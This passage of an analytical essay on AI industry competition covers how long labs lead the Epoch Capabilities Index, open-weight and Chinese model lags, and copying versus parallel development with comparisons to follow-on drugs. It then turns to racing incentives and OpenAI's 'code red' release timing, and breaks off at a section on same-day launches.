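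It is much less clear that Fable 5 overtook GPT-5.5 Pro, the stronger version that OpenAI released alongside GPT-5.5. In June 2026 Epoch put Fable 5 ahead by 161 to 160, as ProPakistani reported. Epoch's analysis of GPT-4's record has GPT-5.5 Pro ahead by 161.3 to 161.0, and the newer table has Fable 5 ahead again, by 162.5 to 161.7. The order changed twice because Epoch refitted the index. In the version with GPT-5.5 Pro ahead, Anthropic did not take the lead in June.

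### Leads by lab

A model's lead often ends because its own maker releases something better. o1-mini lost the top place to o1, for instance, which left OpenAI in front. Grouping Epoch's leading models by company gives longer leads:

| Lab | Took the lead | Days in the lead | Leading models |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 14 March 2023 | 352 | GPT-4 |
| Anthropic | 29 February 2024 | 40 | Claude 3 Opus |
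| OpenAI | 9 April 2024 | 72 | GPT-4 Turbo, GPT-4o |
| Anthropic | 20 June 2024 | 84 | Claude 3.5 Sonnet |
| OpenAI | 12 September 2024 | 194 | o1-mini, o1 |
| Google | 25 March 2025 | 22 | Gemini 2.5 Pro |
| OpenAI | 16 April 2025 | 216 | o3 to GPT-5 Pro |
| Google | 18 November 2025 | 23 | Gemini 3 Pro |
| OpenAI | 11 December 2025 | 180 | GPT-5.2 Pro to GPT-5.5 Pro |
| Anthropic | 9 June 2026 | at least 54 | Claude Fable 5 |

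The nine finished leads lasted a median of 12 weeks, compared with about seven weeks for a single model. OpenAI's leads were usually longer. It held the top place for 86% of the time between GPT-4's release and Fable 5's, and since September 2024 each of its leads has lasted around six months or more. Anthropic and Google lost theirs after three to twelve weeks. Fable 5 was still ahead at the beginning of August 2026.

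Small changes in the scores can also change this table. In the version of the index that Epoch used for its 2026 study of open-weight models, Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro led for two weeks from 19 February, splitting OpenAI's 180-day lead into stretches of 70 and 96 days. In the newer version, that model is 1.6 points behind and never leads.

A model can also top the index without being the one people prefer. SemiAnalysis found that GPT-5.2 beat Claude Opus 4.5 on its own set of benchmarks but did not give users a better experience, because the software around Anthropic's model was better at agentic work.

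### How far behind is each lab?

A separate estimate converts each lab's best ECI score into months behind the frontier, assuming the frontier has risen by about 15 points a year since April 2024, close to Epoch's 14. A lab's gap grows by one month every month between releases and shrinks at once when it releases a better model. The table gives the smallest and largest gaps up to February 2026, with the month of each. A negative number means the lab was ahead of the trend line.

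| Lab | Smallest gap (months) | Largest gap (months) |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | −1.6 (Dec 2024) | 5.7 (Sept 2024) |
| Google DeepMind | −0.6 (May 2024) | 7.2 (May 2024) |
| xAI | 1.0 (July 2025) | 11.5 (Apr 2025) |
| Anthropic | 1.2 (Feb 2025) | 7.1 (Feb 2025) |
| DeepSeek | 1.8 (Jan 2025) | 11.9 (Dec 2024) |
| Alibaba | 3.3 (July 2025) | 10.0 (Apr 2025) |
| Mistral | 4.6 (July 2024) | 17.8 (Feb 2026) |
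| Meta | 5.0 (July 2024) | 19.5 (Feb 2026) |

Anthropic's largest and smallest gaps both fall in the month it released Claude 3.7 Sonnet. It was 7.1 months behind just before the launch and 1.2 months behind just after. Any claim about how far behind a lab is therefore depends heavily on when it is made, and most such claims appear right after a launch, when the gap is smallest. The launch also shows that a feature lag is a poor measure of capability. Anthropic took 165 days to release a reasoning model, but was then only 1.2 months behind the trend.

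A lab that looks far behind can recover quickly. Two months after the estimate put Meta 19.5 months behind, Meta released Muse Spark. It scores 152.6 in Epoch AI's newer table, 6 points below the leader at the time. At a rate of 15 points a year, that gap is about five months.

### Open-weight models

Epoch AI estimated in October 2025 that the best open-weight models trailed the frontier by three months on average, or about 7 points. It repeated the estimate for January to May 2026 and found a gap of four months, or 8 points, with a 90% confidence interval of 7 to 11.

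At 15 points a year, an 8-point gap equals 6.4 months of progress, but Epoch's average lag is four months. The difference comes from how Epoch decides that an open model has caught up. It resamples the benchmark scores many times, refits the index each time, and treats the open model as having plausibly caught up with an earlier leader if it beats that leader in at least 5% of the refits. When Epoch requires the open model's actual score to be higher, the average lag rises to six months, which is close to the 6.4 months implied by the gap in points.

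On 28 May 2026, the last day of Epoch's study, the best open model was Moonshot's Kimi K2.6, which scored 151.6, and the leader was GPT-5.5 Pro, which scored 159.4. At 15 points a year, that gap equals 6.2 months. Gemini 3 Pro had been the first model to pass Kimi K2.6's score, 191 days earlier, so by the strict rule Kimi K2.6 was 6.3 months behind. But its score is uncertain enough that it might be as good as GPT-5.2 Pro, which scored 154.2 and led until 5 February. In that case it was 112 days behind, or 3.7 months. The four-month average is therefore closer to a lower bound on the lag than to a best guess, and six months is a better single estimate.

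It is hard to tell whether the lag grew between the two studies, because the three-month figure is an average over almost three years and the four-month figure covers only five months. Point gaps are not comparable between the studies either. In October 2025 Epoch described 7 points as similar to the gap between o3 and GPT-5, but the newer table puts those two models only 3 points apart.

### Chinese models

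Epoch AI found that Chinese models lagged American ones by an average of seven months between 2023 and the end of 2025, with a range of 4 to 14 months. The longest gap ended in May 2024, when a Chinese model first passed GPT-4.

Chinese models were seven months behind and open models in general were three, even though nearly all the leading Chinese models are open-weight. Part of the reason is that the study of Chinese models counts two models as equal only if their scores are within one point, which is stricter than the 5% test. Also, until mid-2024 the best open models were often American, and Meta's Llama models kept the general lag down.

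In the newer table, the first Chinese model to beat o3 was Kimi K2.5, on 27 January 2026, 286 days after o3's release. o3 had led the index for only 55 days before OpenAI replaced it with o3-pro. A model can therefore lose the lead quickly even when a particular group of rivals takes most of a year to match it.

American leaders and policymakers had taken comfort in estimates of a 6-to-12-month lead over China, according to Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026). Moonshot's Kimi K3, launched on 16 July 2026, seemed to close that gap. Axios reported that it beat Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, OpenAI's newest model, in Arena's front-end coding tests. Interconnects' *Kimi K3 the open weights escalation*, however, put the new gap at perhaps three to five months.

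The ECI supports the upper half of that range. Kimi K3 scores 157.3, between GPT-5.3 Codex, released on 5 February, and GPT-5.4 Pro, released on 5 March. That puts it 4.4 to 5.3 months behind. The day after Kimi K3's launch, the blogger scaling01 got the same range from a preliminary score in *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* (2026).

Other measures of the same model give very different lags. On Artificial Analysis's Intelligence Index, scaling01 found Kimi K3 only 1.2 to 1.6 months behind. Agents and short coding problems make up 58% of that index, and Moonshot's own list of results leaned towards agentic and vision tests. On FrontierMath, a set of very hard maths problems, Kimi K3 was still behind GPT-5.2 Pro, which was seven months old, so its lag there was more than seven months. On some other tests, it was ahead of the best American models.

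### Private and public tests

One analysis found that open models were 4 to 6 months behind on nine public benchmarks, whose questions anyone can study, and 8 to 10 months behind on eight private ones, whose makers keep the questions secret.

The analysis divides each benchmark into levels, usually 5 percentage points apart, and measures the time between the first closed model reaching a level and the first open model doing so. For example, o1-preview reached several levels in September 2024, and DeepSeek R1 reached some of the same ones in January 2025, giving a lag of 4.3 months for each. There are about 110 such lags. The analysis excludes levels that no open model has reached yet, and it dates each lag to the open model's release so that these exclusions don't make recent lags look shorter.

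The obvious explanation for the difference is that developers of open models tune them to public tests. They may train on problems that closely resemble the test questions, or fail to remove the questions from the training data. Either would raise a model's score on that test more than it raised the model's general ability, and would help little with secret questions. Epoch AI also cites evidence that open models do worse on private benchmarks, and says its own estimate may understate the gap for this reason.

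Tuning may not explain the whole difference. People who run private tests often use outside companies to host the Chinese models, so that their questions don't reach the developers, and faults in the hosting can lower a model's score. Some private tests were also partly exposed to closed labs. OpenAI had access to FrontierMath problems, which could have raised its scores and made open models look further behind. All three of the reasoning benchmarks were also private, so some of the gap may come from the subject being tested rather than from the tests being private. But these problems alone probably can't account for a difference of about four months across two sets of tests that don't overlap.

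The same analysis found that the lag was smallest around the release of R1 in January 2025 and has grown since, on both kinds of test. SemiAnalysis, by contrast, found that open models are catching up faster. By its count, they took 8.5 months to match o1-preview but only 4.8 months to match Claude Opus 4.5, which it treats as the first model of the agentic era. Both findings can be true, because closed labs may have moved well ahead of an era's first model by the time an open model matches it. SemiAnalysis also acknowledges that developers can easily tune models to public benchmarks, and its staff still prefer Fable 5 for daily work even though Kimi K3 may score higher on its tests.

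### Models that labs have not released

All these lags compare models that the public can use, or at least that outsiders have tested. Labs finish models before they release them and sometimes keep them back. The effect on a measured lag is:

public lag = true lag + follower's delay − leader's delay

The true lag is the time between the two labs finishing their models, and each delay is the time a lab holds its finished model before release. If the leader finishes 200 days before its rival but waits 114 days to release, while the rival waits 30, the public lag is 116 days, little more than half the true lag. If the follower waits longer than the leader, the public lag is longer than the true lag.

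Public release dates can't establish which lab was ahead, as Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview shows. Anthropic launched it to a limited group on 7 April 2026, but its staff had been able to use a version since 24 February. The model has no official ECI score, but scaling01 estimates 161, with a range of 158 to 166, about the same as Fable 5. Judged by public releases, OpenAI reached that level first, with GPT-5.5 Pro on 23 April, and Anthropic followed 47 days later. But Anthropic may have had a model at that level internally 58 days before OpenAI's release. It is uncertain whether the February version was as good as the one Anthropic launched, and OpenAI presumably also had GPT-5.5 Pro for some time before releasing it.

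If leading labs wait longer to release models after training them, followers could also appear to be catching up when they aren't. SemiAnalysis rejects this as an explanation for the faster catch-up it found. By its figures, OpenAI waited 218 days after training GPT-4 to release it, while Fable 5 came out 114 days after SemiAnalysis assumes Mythos finished training. If these delays have shortened, public lags should have become longer. Two models are thin evidence for a trend, though, and scaling01 suspects that OpenAI and Anthropic were holding back much stronger models when Kimi K3 came out.

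A lag can also be measured forwards, as the time Chinese labs will need to match the best American model that exists now. This has to be a forecast. scaling01 projects that they will match Mythos Preview around 7 March 2027, 11 months after its limited launch, with a range of about 9 to 14 months. That is about twice the backward-looking lag for Kimi K3, which matched models American labs had released 4.4 to 5.3 months earlier. The forward-looking lag is the relevant one for a lab deciding how long it could wait without losing its lead.

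## Do followers copy the leader, or were they already building the same thing?

A release lag is measured from the leader's launch, but the follower may have started work long before then. OpenAI's research tool came out 53 days after Google's. OpenAI may have copied the idea in that time, or both companies may have been building such a tool for months. A leader can slow a copier by keeping its methods secret or launching later, but neither will slow a rival that is already building the same thing.

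### The build-time test

Sometimes the lag is short enough to rule out copying. If a product takes at least *B* days to build, and a rival releases one *L* days after the leader, then:

rival's head start ≥ *B* − *L*

If a rival needs at least 120 days to build a feature and ships it 50 days after the leader, it must have started at least 70 days before the leader's release. When the lag (*L*) is longer than the minimum build time (*B*), the test is inconclusive, because the rival may have started on launch day or years earlier.

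It is hard to find out how long a lab needs to copy a feature, but there is an old estimate for manufactured goods. Mansfield's *R&D and Innovation* (1984) summarises his 1981 study with Schwartz and Wagner of 48 new products in chemicals, drugs, electronics and machinery. They asked firms how much it cost to imitate each product legally, and how long it took from the start of the imitator's own research until its version went on sale. On average, imitation took about 70% as long as developing the original and cost about 65% as much. The cost ratio varied a lot between products, partly because some originals had needed much more research than others.

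If the 70% figure held for AI, rivals starting from nothing when o1 launched could not have matched it as quickly as they did. Reuters reported in November 2023 that OpenAI had made progress on a project called Q*, which observers generally regard as the origin of o1. That was almost ten months before o1-preview came out, and 70% of that time is about 200 days. DeepSeek took 69 days and Anthropic took 165. Either these labs had started before the launch or copying is much easier in AI than in chemicals and machinery. Easier copying is quite plausible, since an AI lab doesn't have to equip a factory for each new product. Deciding between the two explanations requires evidence about particular products.

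### One research tool and one reasoning model

OpenAI's research tool was probably not a copy of Google's. Isa Fulford, who led the work on it, said in a February 2025 podcast interview that the project grew out of OpenAI's early success with reasoning models about a year earlier, roughly ten months before Google launched its tool. OpenAI's tool also ran on a version of o3, which OpenAI announced only nine days after Google's launch, so OpenAI must have begun training the underlying model before Google's launch. That launch may still have affected when OpenAI released its tool.

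The lag alone couldn't have shown any of this, because a simple research tool takes little time to build. Just after OpenAI's launch, a team at Hugging Face, a company that hosts open models, gave itself 24 hours to make an open version. The result scored 55% on GAIA, a set of questions that require web searches and several steps of reasoning, compared with 67% for OpenAI's tool. The team had the big advantage of using OpenAI's own o1 for the reasoning. But for anyone with access to a strong model, *B* for a function match can evidently be as short as a day, so 53 days is plenty of time to copy. Training a model specially for research, as OpenAI did, takes longer.

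DeepSeek's R1-Lite-Preview, which followed o1-preview after 69 days, is a less clear case. DeepSeek later reported that reinforcement learning for the full R1 took about 198 hours for an experimental version and 80 hours for the final one on 512 chips, or less than 12 days in total. R1-Lite used a smaller base model, so its training probably took no longer. DeepSeek could therefore have started in September and finished by November if it already knew the training recipe. Finding the recipe has no obvious minimum time, because a lab might do it in a week or not at all.

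DeepSeek had developed part of its approach before OpenAI released o1. In February 2024, seven months before o1-preview, it published DeepSeekMath, a maths model, along with GRPO, the reinforcement learning method it later used for R1. GRPO has a model answer the same question several times and reinforces the answers that score above the group's average, so there is no need to train a second model as a judge. After R1 came out, Mark Chen, a research leader at OpenAI, wrote that DeepSeek had independently found some of the core ideas behind o1. It is unknown whether DeepSeek would have combined these ideas that autumn if OpenAI had not released o1.

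### How a rival can follow quickly

Labs often arrive at the same idea because they read the same research and use similar chips, so an approach becomes practical for several of them at once. Moonshot presented its reasoning model, Kimi k1.5, on the same day that DeepSeek released R1. Both companies had found that fairly simple rewards for correct answers were enough to train such a model, and neither had time to copy the other. But both could have got the idea of building one from o1, so the timing is better evidence that several labs were able to build a reasoning model than that they all chose that goal independently.

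Published methods spread faster than unpublished ones. *How Rapidly Does Science Leak Out?* used citations to measure how long ideas take to travel between American companies, and found that the most common delay was 3.3 years for science and 4.8 years for technology. AI researchers post their papers online as soon as they finish them, so the delay for a method like GRPO can be just weeks. A rival that builds on a published method may seem to have copied the leader's product, but it needs no access to that product and may have started work long before it launched.

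Staff who change jobs take unpublished knowledge with them. Over a century, competitors took less and less time to enter a market, which Agarwal and Gort attribute largely to easier transfer of knowledge and skills between firms, helped by growing markets. In mid-2025 Meta hired several people who had worked on OpenAI's reasoning models and made one of them, Shengjia Zhao, chief scientist of its new AI lab. Roughly nine months later it released Muse Spark, the model that closed most of its gap to the frontier. Meta was also spending heavily on computing power, so it is hard to say how much the new staff contributed to the recovery.

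Information also leaks without anyone changing jobs. A year after his chapter on imitation, Mansfield published a survey of 100 American firms, which found that rivals generally learned about a company's development decisions within 12 to 18 months and knew in detail how a new product or process worked within about a year. At those speeds, competitors would know about a product that took ten years to develop long before it went on sale, but one that took six months would usually surprise them. AI news travels faster. The Q* report gave rivals ten months to think about OpenAI's project before they saw o1. A lab that starts before the leader's release can therefore still be following the leader.

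Distillation, which means training one model on the outputs of another, can be fast. In early 2025, researchers mainly from Stanford and the University of Washington trained an open model from Alibaba on 1,000 questions, each paired with reasoning written by Google's Flash Thinking. Training took 26 minutes on 16 chips, and the new model, s1, beat o1-preview on competition maths. The researchers needed a good model to start from and a rival's reasoning to learn from, but with both available, *B* was close to zero.

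OpenAI made distillation, which is training on another model's outputs, harder by hiding o1's reasoning text, although rivals could still collect its final answers. In January 2025 the company said it had seen signs that DeepSeek had trained on outputs from OpenAI's models. DeepSeek later told the reviewers of its R1 paper that R1 had not learned from reasoning examples generated by those models. OpenAI's complaint and Chen's remark could both be true, because a lab can discover a training method by itself and still use a rival's answers as data. A lab that depends on distillation is copying in the ordinary sense, since it can't begin distilling until it has access to the leader's model.

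A launch can help rivals even if they learn nothing about how the product works. OpenAI's announcement of o1 included charts showing that scores rose with more reinforcement learning and with more time to think. A lab with several half-explored ideas could then drop the others and concentrate on this one. This help leaves no trace in the rival's product, so it is almost impossible to measure. It presumably matters most when labs doubt that something will work at all, as many did with reasoning. It would matter less for office agents, because coding agents had already shown by 2026 that the method worked.

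A rival may also have a finished product waiting, so the lag doesn't show how long the product took to build. o3 was released 117 days after it was announced, and a delay of that length could explain many of the lags between rival products. However, there is no public evidence that any lab has held back a finished model to answer a competitor.

Lastly, AI now writes much of the software, which shortens build times. Anthropic's staff said they built Claude Cowork in about a week and a half, with Claude Code writing all of the code. They already had the underlying model and software, but some rivals had equivalents. If an office agent takes ten days to build, even the quickest follower, at 44 days, had more than four times as long as it needed to copy one. As the build time *B* falls, fewer lags will be shorter than it, so the build-time test will prove parallel work in fewer cases. The test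 will remain useful mainly for products that need a newly trained model.

### What happened with medicines

AI labs rarely publish project start dates. Drug companies leave a much better record because they file patents and need permission to test a new drug on people. Researchers can use the dates of these patents and permissions to check whether companies that seemed to copy a successful drug had started developing their own before regulators approved the original.

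The first drug of a new type to win approval is called first-in-class, and later ones that work in the same way are called follow-on or "me-too" drugs. *Competitiveness in follow-on drug R&D* (DiMasi and Faden, 2011) examined patents and development histories from five decades and concluded that the companies had mostly been racing to develop the same kind of drug, although critics of the industry have long regarded follow-on drugs as wasteful imitations. *Follow-on drugs* (Giordanetto, Boström and Tyrchan, 2011) used 74 first-in-class and follow-on pairs from that work and found that the two drugs had very similar chemical structures in 70% of the pairs, so close resemblance is weak evidence of copying.

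The most detailed figures come from an earlier study of 72 drug classes and 235 follow-on drugs, DiMasi and Paquette's *The Economics of Follow-on Drug Research and Development* (2004). The median time between the first and second drugs in a class fell from 10.2 years for classes that began in the 1970s to 1.2 years for those that began in the late 1990s. Some gaps were under a week. Regulators approved the fertility drugs Gonal-F and Follistim on the same day in September 1997, and the heart drug Integrilin four days after its rival Aggrastat in 1998.

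Developing a drug takes 10 to 15 years on average. In the 18 drug classes that opened between 1995 and 1998, the second drug arrived at most 6.7 years after the first, so every one of those second drugs was probably in development before the first reached the market. But in 11 of the 20 classes from the 1960s and 1970s, the second drug took more than ten years to arrive, which left enough time to develop it from scratch after the first came out.

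The development records support the same conclusion. This table shows the share of follow-on drugs that had reached each stage before regulators approved the first drug in their class. Phase III is the last and largest round of trials. The last column shows how long follow-on drugs had to win approval before the study's data ended in 2003.

| First drug approved | Already synthesised | Already tested in people | Already in phase III | Years of follow-up |
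|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1960s | 32% | 17% | 3% | 34–44 |
| 1970s | 45% | 27% | 13% | 24–34 |
| 1980–84 | 85% | 50% | 11% | 19–24 |
| 1985–89 | 100% | 67% | 39% | 14–19 |
| 1990–94 | 100% | 92% | 45% | 9–14 |
| 1995–98 | 100% | 96% | 67% | 5–9 |

These numbers probably overstate the change because they leave out slow followers, the same omission that makes recent lags look short in lists of completed AI matches. A company that saw a new drug in 1997 and started from nothing would not have had its own version approved by 2003, so its drug is missing from the table. The shares for the late 1990s would therefore be close to 100% even if copying were common. DiMasi and Paquette think this hardly matters, because latecomers have little reason to enter a class that already has several drugs. The figures for 1985–89 are more reliable, since most copiers would have had time to finish, and even in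 those years two thirds of follow-on drugs were in human testing before the first approval. Some of the shares are based on only about a dozen drugs with known dates.

Later studies are open to the same doubt. *Competition Quickly Follows First-In-Class Approvals* (Mezher, 2015) covers 40 drug classes that opened between 1998 and 2011. When regulators approved the first drug in a class, 66% of the later ones had already reached phase I, the first trials in people. For classes that opened from 2005 on, the share was 90%. The increase may be real, but the newer classes had also had less time to attract copiers. *Competitive Development in Pharmacologic Classes* (2016), which covers 43 classes and 79 later drugs, puts the median time to a second approval at 2.7 years. The median was 1.2 years in the late 1990s, so lags stopped shrinking after that.

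Companies can copy a rival's drug before it is approved, because the leader's patents and trial results become public years earlier. So although every later drug in the 2015 research had a patent on file somewhere before the first one's American approval, as Pharmafile reported, some may still have been copies. The best evidence against copying is the order of the trials. Since the early 1990s, almost a third of follow-on drugs entered clinical testing before the drug that beat them to market, according to Tufts CSDD (2009), the drug-development research centre where DiMasi worked.

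The centre gets part of its funding from drug companies, and an industry association paid for some of the 2011 study. The finding suits the industry because it counters the charge that me-too drugs are mere copies. But the approval dates are public, and the near-simultaneous approvals are hard to explain any other way.

Approval dates alone could easily make this race look like quick imitation, and launch dates could do the same for AI. But parallel work is easier to recognise in AI, because outsiders often first hear of a product when it launches, whereas a drug's approval follows years of public information about it. An AI lab that began work before a rival's launch is therefore more likely to have had the idea independently, unless the rival's project had leaked.

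### Which AI products look copied?

The evidence for parallel work is strongest for products that needed specially trained models. OpenAI's research tool is the clearest case, because a developer has said roughly when the project began. OpenAI's Operator is another case. In February 2024, eight months before Anthropic released computer use, the technology news site The Information reported that OpenAI was developing agents to operate a user's device. Google's Project Mariner was probably parallel work too, since it came 50 days after Anthropic's beta, which is very little time to build and test a prototype in response.

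Microsoft's Copilot Cowork is the clearest case of following a particular product, since its name echoes Claude Cowork. But Microsoft built it on Anthropic's technology with Anthropic's cooperation, so it was closer to licensing than to imitation. Perplexity's Deep Research also looks like a response, since it came out 12 days after OpenAI's tool of the same name. Perplexity already had a search engine and would have needed to add fairly little. But the short lag is also consistent with Perplexity having worked on it since Google's launch or earlier.

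For several other products, the dates fit both explanations. OpenAI's Codex CLI came 51 days after Claude Code, which is enough time to write a terminal program around an existing model. xAI's DeepSearch came 17 days after OpenAI's research tool and 70 days after Google's. R1-Lite also fits both explanations, because DeepSeek had developed a key method early but may have needed to see o1 to know what to do with it.

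Some products involve both copying and parallel development. Google had announced its coding agent Jules before Anthropic released Claude Code, so it didn't get the idea of a coding agent from Anthropic. But Gemini CLI, which Google released four months after Claude Code, runs in the terminal as Claude Code does. Google may have developed coding agents in parallel and copied the idea of putting one in the terminal.

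### What a later launch would change

How much a leader gains by waiting depends on which kind of rival it has. Suppose the leader releases its product on day *R*, a rival needs *C* days to copy it, and the same rival would finish its own version on day *P* without any help. The rival's product then arrives on whichever day comes first:

rival's release = min(*P*, *R* + *C*)

If the leader delays its release by 60 days, a pure copier also ships 60 days later and the lag stays the same. A parallel developer still ships on its original date, so the lag shrinks and the leader may no longer be first. If Google had delayed its research tool by 60 days, it would have launched on 9 February 2025, a week after OpenAI's. If Anthropic had delayed Claude Cowork by 60 days, Microsoft probably could not have released Copilot Cowork on its actual date, because Microsoft was building on Anthropic's work.

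Secrecy slows rivals who copy the leader, but not those already building the same thing. OpenAI hid o1's reasoning from the start, yet five rivals had reasoning models within 165 days. Legal protection may not help much even against copiers. In Mansfield's sample, patents raised the cost of imitation by less than 20% for 23 of the 33 patented products, and competitors imitated about 60% of the patented innovations within four years.

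Many rivals probably fall between the two types. A lab may have a small team on a project and move more people onto it after a competitor's launch, which brings *P* forward. If the leader waits, that lab speeds up later and finishes later, though not by the full length of the wait. For example, a rival might be 100 days from finishing when the leader launches, then double its speed and finish 50 days later. If the leader had waited another 60 days, the rival would have had 40 days of work left at the launch and finished 20 days after it. That is day 80 instead of day 50, so the 60-day wait would have delayed the rival by only 30 days.

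## Is a short lag a sign of competitive pressure?

A lab with a rival close behind could easily come second, so it has a reason to hurry. But if the rival will match its product within weeks anyway, coming first brings only a few weeks alone in the market. The incentive to hurry depends on both:

value of gaining a week = rise in the chance of being first × worth of being first

A short lag raises the first factor and lowers the second, so the incentive can go up or down.

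### A numerical example

Suppose a lab expects to release a product at about the same time as its only rival, but doesn't know the rival's exact date. In a close race, the rival is equally likely to release on any day from 35 days before the lab to 35 days after. In a loose race, the range is 140 days either way. Each day alone in the market is worth $1 million.

Gaining a week raises a lab's chance of being first by 7/70, or 10 percentage points, in the close race and by 7/280, or 2.5 points, in the loose race. The winner gets an average of 17.5 days alone in the close race, worth $17.5 million, and 70 days in the loose race, worth $70 million. Multiplying the added chance of winning by the value of winning gives $1.75 million in both races, so the incentive to gain a week is the same.

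The factors cancel only because each day alone is worth the same amount. The table shows the value of gaining a week under two other assumptions:

| What being first is worth | Close race | Loose race |
|---|---|---|
| $1 million for each day alone | $1.75 million | $1.75 million |
| The same, plus $20 million in lasting benefits | $3.75 million | $2.25 million |
| $1 million a day, but nothing for the first 14 days | $0.63 million | $1.42 million |

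Lasting benefits, such as publicity or customers who sign up and stay, make the close race more intense because a lab can win them with a one-day lead. In the last row, customers take two weeks to notice a new product, so a short lead gains a lab very little and the loose race is more intense.

This calculation assumes every win is of average length. A more exact version would value each win by its own length and count the extra days for a lab that was going to be first anyway. That narrows the differences but doesn't reverse them. The close race still has the stronger incentive when benefits last ($5.9 million versus $4.1 million) and the weaker incentive when customers are slow ($2.5 million versus $3.2 million).

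### Why close rivals may race harder

Economists have studied the first factor with models of patent races. *Dynamic R&D Competition* (Grossman and Shapiro, 1985) models two firms that must each complete two equally difficult stages of research, and the first to finish both wins a prize. Each firm chooses how fast to work, and each increase in speed costs more than the last. A firm speeds up until the cost of a little more speed equals what it expects to gain from it.

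The leader always works harder than the follower, but both work harder if the follower catches up. A firm that is comfortably ahead is already in a valuable position, so it gains less by finishing. Once its rival draws level, the firm has more to lose and the rival has more to gain.

How much faster two firms work when they are level depends on their costs. In a simple case, cost rises with the square of speed and there are no fixed costs or discounting. The firm that is one stage ahead then works at 57% of the speed that both adopt once they are level, and the follower works at 38% of that speed.

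Harris and Vickers (1987), in *Racing with Uncertainty*, reached a similar result with a different model. In their model, effort increases as the gap between the competitors narrows, and the leader works harder than the follower.

These results support the usual reading of short lags, but Grossman and Shapiro assume that the first finisher takes the whole prize, even if the second finishes a day later. In AI, a close second can still sell its product, so the winner of a close race has little time alone in the market and gets a smaller prize. In the simple case above, the leader slows down when its rival catches up if this shrinks the winner's prize by more than about 45%.

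The model also assumes that each firm can see how far its rival has got. AI labs know much less about one another, and often learn how close a race is only when a rival launches something. If so, labs should change their plans soon after a rival's launch, and these changes are easier to look for than a general level of effort.

### What a head start is worth

The second factor depends on how much firms profit from being early. *Appropriating the Returns from Industrial Research and Development* (Levin, Klevorick and colleagues, 1987) surveyed 650 research managers in 130 American manufacturing industries. The managers rated ways of protecting a new product's competitive advantage on a scale from 1 (not at all effective) to 7 (very effective). Lead time scored 5.41, second only to sales and service efforts at 5.59. Patents scored 4.33.

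*Protecting Their Intellectual Assets* (Cohen, Nelson and Walsh, 2000) reports similar results from a later survey, which American industrial labs answered in 1994. On average, the labs said lead time had effectively protected just over half of their recent product innovations, about the same share as secrecy. In computers and communications equipment, lead time was the main form of protection.

But head starts in these industries were much longer than those in AI. Levin and colleagues also asked how long a competitor would need to duplicate a new product and significantly affect the market. For a major unpatented product, the typical answer was one to three years in 89 of 129 industries, and less than six months in only three. Even for an ordinary unpatented product, it was less than six months in only 18. First followers in AI usually take two or three months, so the managers' high opinion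 of lead time doesn't show that such a short lead is worth much.

A short lead could still be valuable if it helps a company win customers who stay. Cohen and colleagues found that reliance on lead time tended to accompany reliance on a firm's sales, service and manufacturing capabilities. A firm with a strong sales force can turn a few months' lead into long contracts, a lasting benefit like the $20 million in the example. A lab whose customers can easily switch models would gain less from the same lead.

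There is little public evidence on how much an AI lab benefits from a lead. Google released Gemini 3 Pro on 18 November 2025 and led on general capability for about three weeks. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, later said that Gemini 3 had affected the company's metrics less than it had feared, according to The Standard's *OpenAI launches GPT-5.2 after code red push*. Altman had an obvious reason to play down the damage, but if his statement is accurate, being behind for three weeks did OpenAI fairly little harm.

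Even so, OpenAI could have been under considerable pressure, because it had already rearranged much of its work by the time it could see how small the loss was.

### Releases that labs moved

When a lab changes a release date because of a rival, that is more direct evidence of racing pressure than any lag. Two such cases at OpenAI are fairly well documented.

DeepSeek released its reasoning model R1 on 20 January 2025. Business Standard's *DeepSeek's AI model impresses, but OpenAI's Sam Altman promises better* (2025) reported that about a week later, Altman called it impressive in a post on X and wrote that "we will pull up some releases". Chief executives rarely say so openly that they are releasing products sooner because of a competitor.

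It is less clear that OpenAI did so. BGR guessed in *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman Responds To DeepSeek Hype* (2025) that the post referred to o3, which OpenAI had already announced. Altman had said in December that the smaller o3-mini would arrive around the end of January, and it came out on 31 January. The full o3 didn't come out until April. OpenAI's research tool, released on 2 February, is a better candidate for an early release, since OpenAI had given no public date for it, but that also means nobody outside the company can tell whether it came out early. The post shows that Altman felt pressure or wanted to look ready for it, but it doesn't show that OpenAI moved any release forward.

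The second case began on 1 December 2025, two weeks after the release of Gemini 3 Pro. Altman sent staff a memo declaring a "code red" and calling for a "surge" to improve ChatGPT, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI CEO Urges ‘Code Red’ ChatGPT Push as Rivals Move In* (2025). He told them to delay other work, including agents and advertising. OpenAI released GPT-5.2 on 11 December.

*OpenAI rushes out new AI model after 'code red' declared* (The Independent, 2025) says that The Verge had reported a few days earlier that OpenAI was bringing GPT-5.2 forward under pressure from competitors. According to The Verge's article, which Techyes reproduced, OpenAI had planned the launch for later in December and then chose 9 December. If the original date was 31 December, the actual release on 11 December was 20 days early and cut OpenAI's lag behind Gemini 3 Pro from 43 days to 23. If the original date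 was in the middle of the month, the release was only a few days early.

OpenAI gave a different account. *OpenAI aims to silence concerns it is falling behind* (Kahn, 2025) reports that Fidji Simo, who runs OpenAI's applications business, said the code red had helped with the release but was not why it came out that week. She said the company had worked on the model for many months. OpenAI also said outside testers had used it for several weeks, which, as Kahn points out, means OpenAI had finished it before the code red.

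Both accounts could be largely true. OpenAI didn't build GPT-5.2 in response to Gemini 3, but competition could still have led it to change the launch date before Altman wrote the memo. The Verge relied on unnamed sources, while OpenAI had an interest in not seeming to rush. International Business Times UK's *Sam Altman's OpenAI Rushes GPT-5.2 to Market After 'Code Red'* (2025) reports that some employees wanted to postpone the launch to improve the model, which fits The Verge's account better. Competition probably brought the release forward by between a few days and three weeks.

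The code red also slowed OpenAI's other products, including agents and advertising. Competitive pressure caused these delays, but someone measuring the lags might conclude that OpenAI was under less pressure. Lags can be misleading in this way whenever a lab moves staff and computing power from one product to another.

Google had declared its own code red earlier, after OpenAI launched ChatGPT (Goldman, 2025, *Sam Altman declares ‘Code Red’ as Google’s Gemini surges*). ChatGPT came out on 30 November 2022, and Google opened its answer, Bard, to the public 111 days later, on 21 March 2023. That lag is almost five times OpenAI's 23 days, but the difference is weak evidence that Google was under less pressure, because OpenAI had a nearly finished model when its rival launched and Google had more work to do before it could release a chatbot.

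Code reds are also fairly common at OpenAI. Altman said they have usually lasted six or eight weeks, according to Windows Central. This suggests pressure comes in bursts, which an average lag over several years would hide.

### Releases on the same day

Commentators often point to rival labs launching on the same day as a sign of racing. OpenAI and Anthropic did this at least three times in 2026:

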